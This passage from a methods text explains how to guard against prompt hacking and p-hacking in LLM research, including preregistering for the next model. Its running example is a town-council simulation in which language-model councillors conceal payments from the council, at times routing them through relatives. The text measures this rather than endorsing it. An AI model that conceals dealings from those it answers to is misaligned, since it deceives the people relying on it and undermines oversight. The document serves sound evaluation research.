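Horton, Filippas and Manning, in their February 2026 revision of Horton's paper, acknowledge the danger of "prompt hacking", in which researchers try many prompts and report only the favourable ones. To counter it, they propose publishing all the code and showing the results under many variations of the prompt.

One paper's example is a survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. The researchers translated it into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other products, places or events, and ten more designed to make respondents answer differently. Letting a model write the variations is a good idea because it takes part of the choice away from the researcher.

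Vaccaro objects that open code reveals only the final path and leaves the checking to reviewers, who have neither the time nor the budget. This objection is weaker for findings that come from chance, because any reader with the code can check them. If the town council's "8%" configuration really has a rate of 2%, a reader can run it 50 times in an afternoon and will probably see one violation or none. The objection holds for findings that depend on one wording, because a rerun would confirm the result every time.

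Variations help with the second problem only if the researcher reports all of them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the study of text labelling described earlier, found that at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference. A researcher could also select from these combinations to assemble a convincing set of "robustness checks". Requiring a result to hold in several independently chosen configurations made such manipulation harder.

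### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah, restores the missing guarantee by making the researcher wait. The protocol has four steps:

1. Finish the procedure using current models.
2. Register it, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
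4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

Nobody can tune a prompt to a model that has not been released. The rule for which models are eligible has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, for example by naming the model families, a maximum price and a maximum share of invalid answers. In the study, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. In one, language models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share of AI reviews should be zero, and a configuration counted as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and a configuration counted as hacked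 if it picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

The study tested 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations, which varied the framing, examples, sampling settings and number of items per prompt. Whenever a configuration hacked one model, the team checked whether it also hacked the next model.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked combinations | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
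| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

At least 60% of the hacks were still blocked when the configuration was chosen strategically, for example by picking the one with the highest rate so far. With models from only one company, at least 50% were blocked, although some of those samples were small.

The team also followed its own protocol. It registered the study on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked GPT-5.4, the latest model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate is wide, from 42% to 99.6%. GPT-5.4 was missing from the registered list of earlier models, but this makes little difference, because all five configurations that had hacked GPT-5.3, the last model on the list, also failed on Grok 4.20.

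In the food-diary task, 24% of all valid combinations counted as hacked. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 76% of the hacks would fail to carry over, slightly more than the 72.7% observed. Many of the hacks were also tiny, and only two of the 44 reached 59%, the paper's threshold for statistical significance with 100 pairs. In the peer-review task, 12% of combinations were hacked but 26% of the hacks carried over, so success there did have some tendency to repeat across models.

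Registration therefore protects mostly by allowing the researcher only one attempt. Four of the six models released after registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false result, so a researcher who waited for a new model without committing to a configuration could usually have found such a configuration.

The team also created real effects by resampling the diaries, to test whether the safeguard would still let them through. The next model detected these effects about as often as the original model did on resampled data.

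#### Why it does not fit a violation rate

In both tasks, the language model is a measuring instrument. The share of AI-written reviews from 2020 is zero whichever model measures it, so two models that give different shares can't both be right. In the town council simulation, the researcher is studying the model itself. If councillors conceal payments in 10% of runs with model A and 1% with its successor, both rates can be correct, so the second isn't evidence against the first.

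Models often respond very differently to the same change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues, one change of persona format moved cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and 1 point in another. Someone who registered the effect on the first model and tested it on the second would have discarded a real finding. A claim about one model has to be confirmed on that model, before its provider withdraws or changes it.

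The protocol does suit claims about models in general, such as "bare instructions lead to more concealed payments than detailed ones". Such a claim should also hold for the next model, so a failure there counts against it, although one new model is only one observation.

It also suits the judge, which is a measuring instrument. The researcher can register that the next eligible model will rescore the saved traces under the same rubric. The researcher cannot have tuned the rubric to how that model scores, and no simulation has to run again. If the new judge gives a much lower violation rate, someone has to read the traces on which the two judges disagree, because either could be wrong.

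### What new seeds, wordings and scenarios can confirm

For a claim about model A, the researcher can collect several kinds of fresh data without changing the model.

| What is new | What success supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | This exact configuration has a high rate | The result may depend on one wording |
| Prompt wordings | The result holds for instructions of this kind | It may depend on one scenario |
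| Scenarios | The result holds for situations of this kind | It may hold only for this model |
| The model | The result is not peculiar to one model | The judge may make the same mistake throughout |

Rerunning the same prompt with new seeds removes the winner's curse, but it cannot show whether a high rate comes from an odd phrase in the prompt. The rerun is enough for a developer who uses that exact prompt.

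Rerunning a simulation with new wordings tests whether the result depended on the original phrasing. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers to a trolley problem 14% of the time in one prompt format and 100% of the time in another, and the original study's headline result disappeared when the replication used equivalent wordings. Rerunning the original wording with new seeds would not have revealed this dependence on phrasing.

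The number of new wordings limits how broadly the researcher can generalize, however many runs each one gets. Suppose a colleague writes ten rephrasings and the effect clearly appears in all of them. If the effect appeared in only 74% of the rephrasings the colleague might have written, the chance of ten successes out of ten would be 5%. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that it appears in at least 74% of those possible rephrasings. With three new scenarios and three successes, the figure is only 37%.

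Scenarios are also the hardest kind of fresh data to choose well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains that what a result generalizes to depends on how the researcher sampled the scenarios. Simulating three elections in three invented towns mostly tests elections. The study would support a broader claim if, after registration, a program drew at random from a list of many kinds of pressure. Success with familiar scenarios is weak evidence about new ones. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) found it substantially harder to predict a model's results in a new scenario than on new questions within a familiar one.

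Held-back wordings and scenarios no longer provide a fresh test once the researcher has seen the results. Someone who rewrites the hypothesis after a failure and tests it on the same ten wordings is searching again, and needs ten new ones to confirm the revised hypothesis.

### A registration for the town council

The researcher has 6,000 runs and wants to know whether any of the 120 configurations makes model A's councillors conceal payments in more than 2% of runs. A registration could contain the following:

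| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Estimand | For each configuration, the probability that a run contains at least one concealed payment. Also the equally weighted average over all 120. |
| Family | All 120 configurations. The null hypothesis for each is a rate of at most 2%. |
| Error rate | At most a 5% chance of any false claim, with 4% for single configurations and 1% for new wordings. |
| Rubric | A payment is concealed if the payer has not told the whole council before the vote. Telling one colleague is not disclosure, and neither is saying that things are "settled". |
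| Judge | A named language model flags suspicious traces. A person reads each one, and only violations that this person confirms count in the tests. |
| Allocation | 25 screening runs of each configuration, in random order. Then 2,400 new runs, divided equally among the configurations with at least 2 confirmed violations. |
| Stopping rule | No test until all the second-stage runs are finished. A run that crashes restarts once, and counts as clean if it crashes again. If the model version changes, the current stage starts over. |
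| Confirmation set | The 2,400 new runs, plus 600 runs with wordings that the researcher has never seen. |
| Pilot history | Eight earlier wordings and 200 runs, none of which count. |

The registration also has an appendix with every prompt, the exact model version and the sampling settings.

Before the first run, a colleague writes ten rephrasings of each of the five prompt wordings for the confirmation set and withholds them from the researcher. If the second stage produces a discovery, the researcher receives the ten rephrasings of the wording used in that discovery. If there are several discoveries, the researcher receives only the ten for the worst one. The researcher then runs each rephrasing 60 times with the same persona set and scenario.

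If model A has the rates assumed earlier and the judge has a sensitivity of 90%, about ten configurations reach the second stage, eight with a true rate of 10%. Each of the ten gets 240 new runs. As in the earlier two-stage design, the Bonferroni correction covers only these ten, so a discovery requires at least 12 confirmed violations, or 5% of runs. Violations the judge misses can hide a discovery but can't create one. For the new wordings, the researcher tests the combined rate, and a discovery requires at least 22 violations in 600 runs.

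The screening runs also give the average over all 120 configurations, since each configuration had the same number of runs. To correct that average for missed violations, a person reads a random tenth of the screening traces that the judge passed. In all, someone has to read roughly 850 traces.

The researcher can write the sentences for the paper before the first run and leave only the numbers blank. The numbers below are invented.

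| Outcome | Sentence in the paper |
|---|---|
| No configuration passes | "We did not establish a rate above 2% in any of the 120 configurations. Our design would miss a configuration with a rate of 10% about one time in three." |
| A configuration passes, and so do the new wordings | "With the bare wording, the second persona set and an approaching election, model A's councillors concealed payments in at least 21 of 240 new runs (8.8%, interval 4% to 15%). The average rate over ten unseen rephrasings was also above 2% (41 of 600 runs)." |
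| A configuration passes, but the new wordings do not | "Under this exact wording, model A's councillors concealed payments in at least 21 of 240 new runs (8.8%, interval 4% to 15%). We did not establish an average rate above 2% over ten rephrasings (9 of 600 runs)." |
| The provider withdraws the model before the end | "We could not complete the registered test. The results so far are exploratory." |
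| Someone notices an unplanned pattern | "In seven traces, councillors paid contractors through relatives. We had not planned to look for this and have not tested how often it happens." |

In all of these cases, the paper gives the average over the 120 configurations and the counts for each configuration. The 4% to 15% interval is wider than an ordinary 95% interval because it allows for the researcher singling out one of ten configurations.

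The 240 new runs show that the original prompt has a problem even in the third outcome, which may look like a failed confirmation, so a developer who uses that prompt should change it. The developer could look for a replacement among the ten rephrasings, although 60 runs of one of them without a violation would still be compatible with a violation rate of almost 5%.
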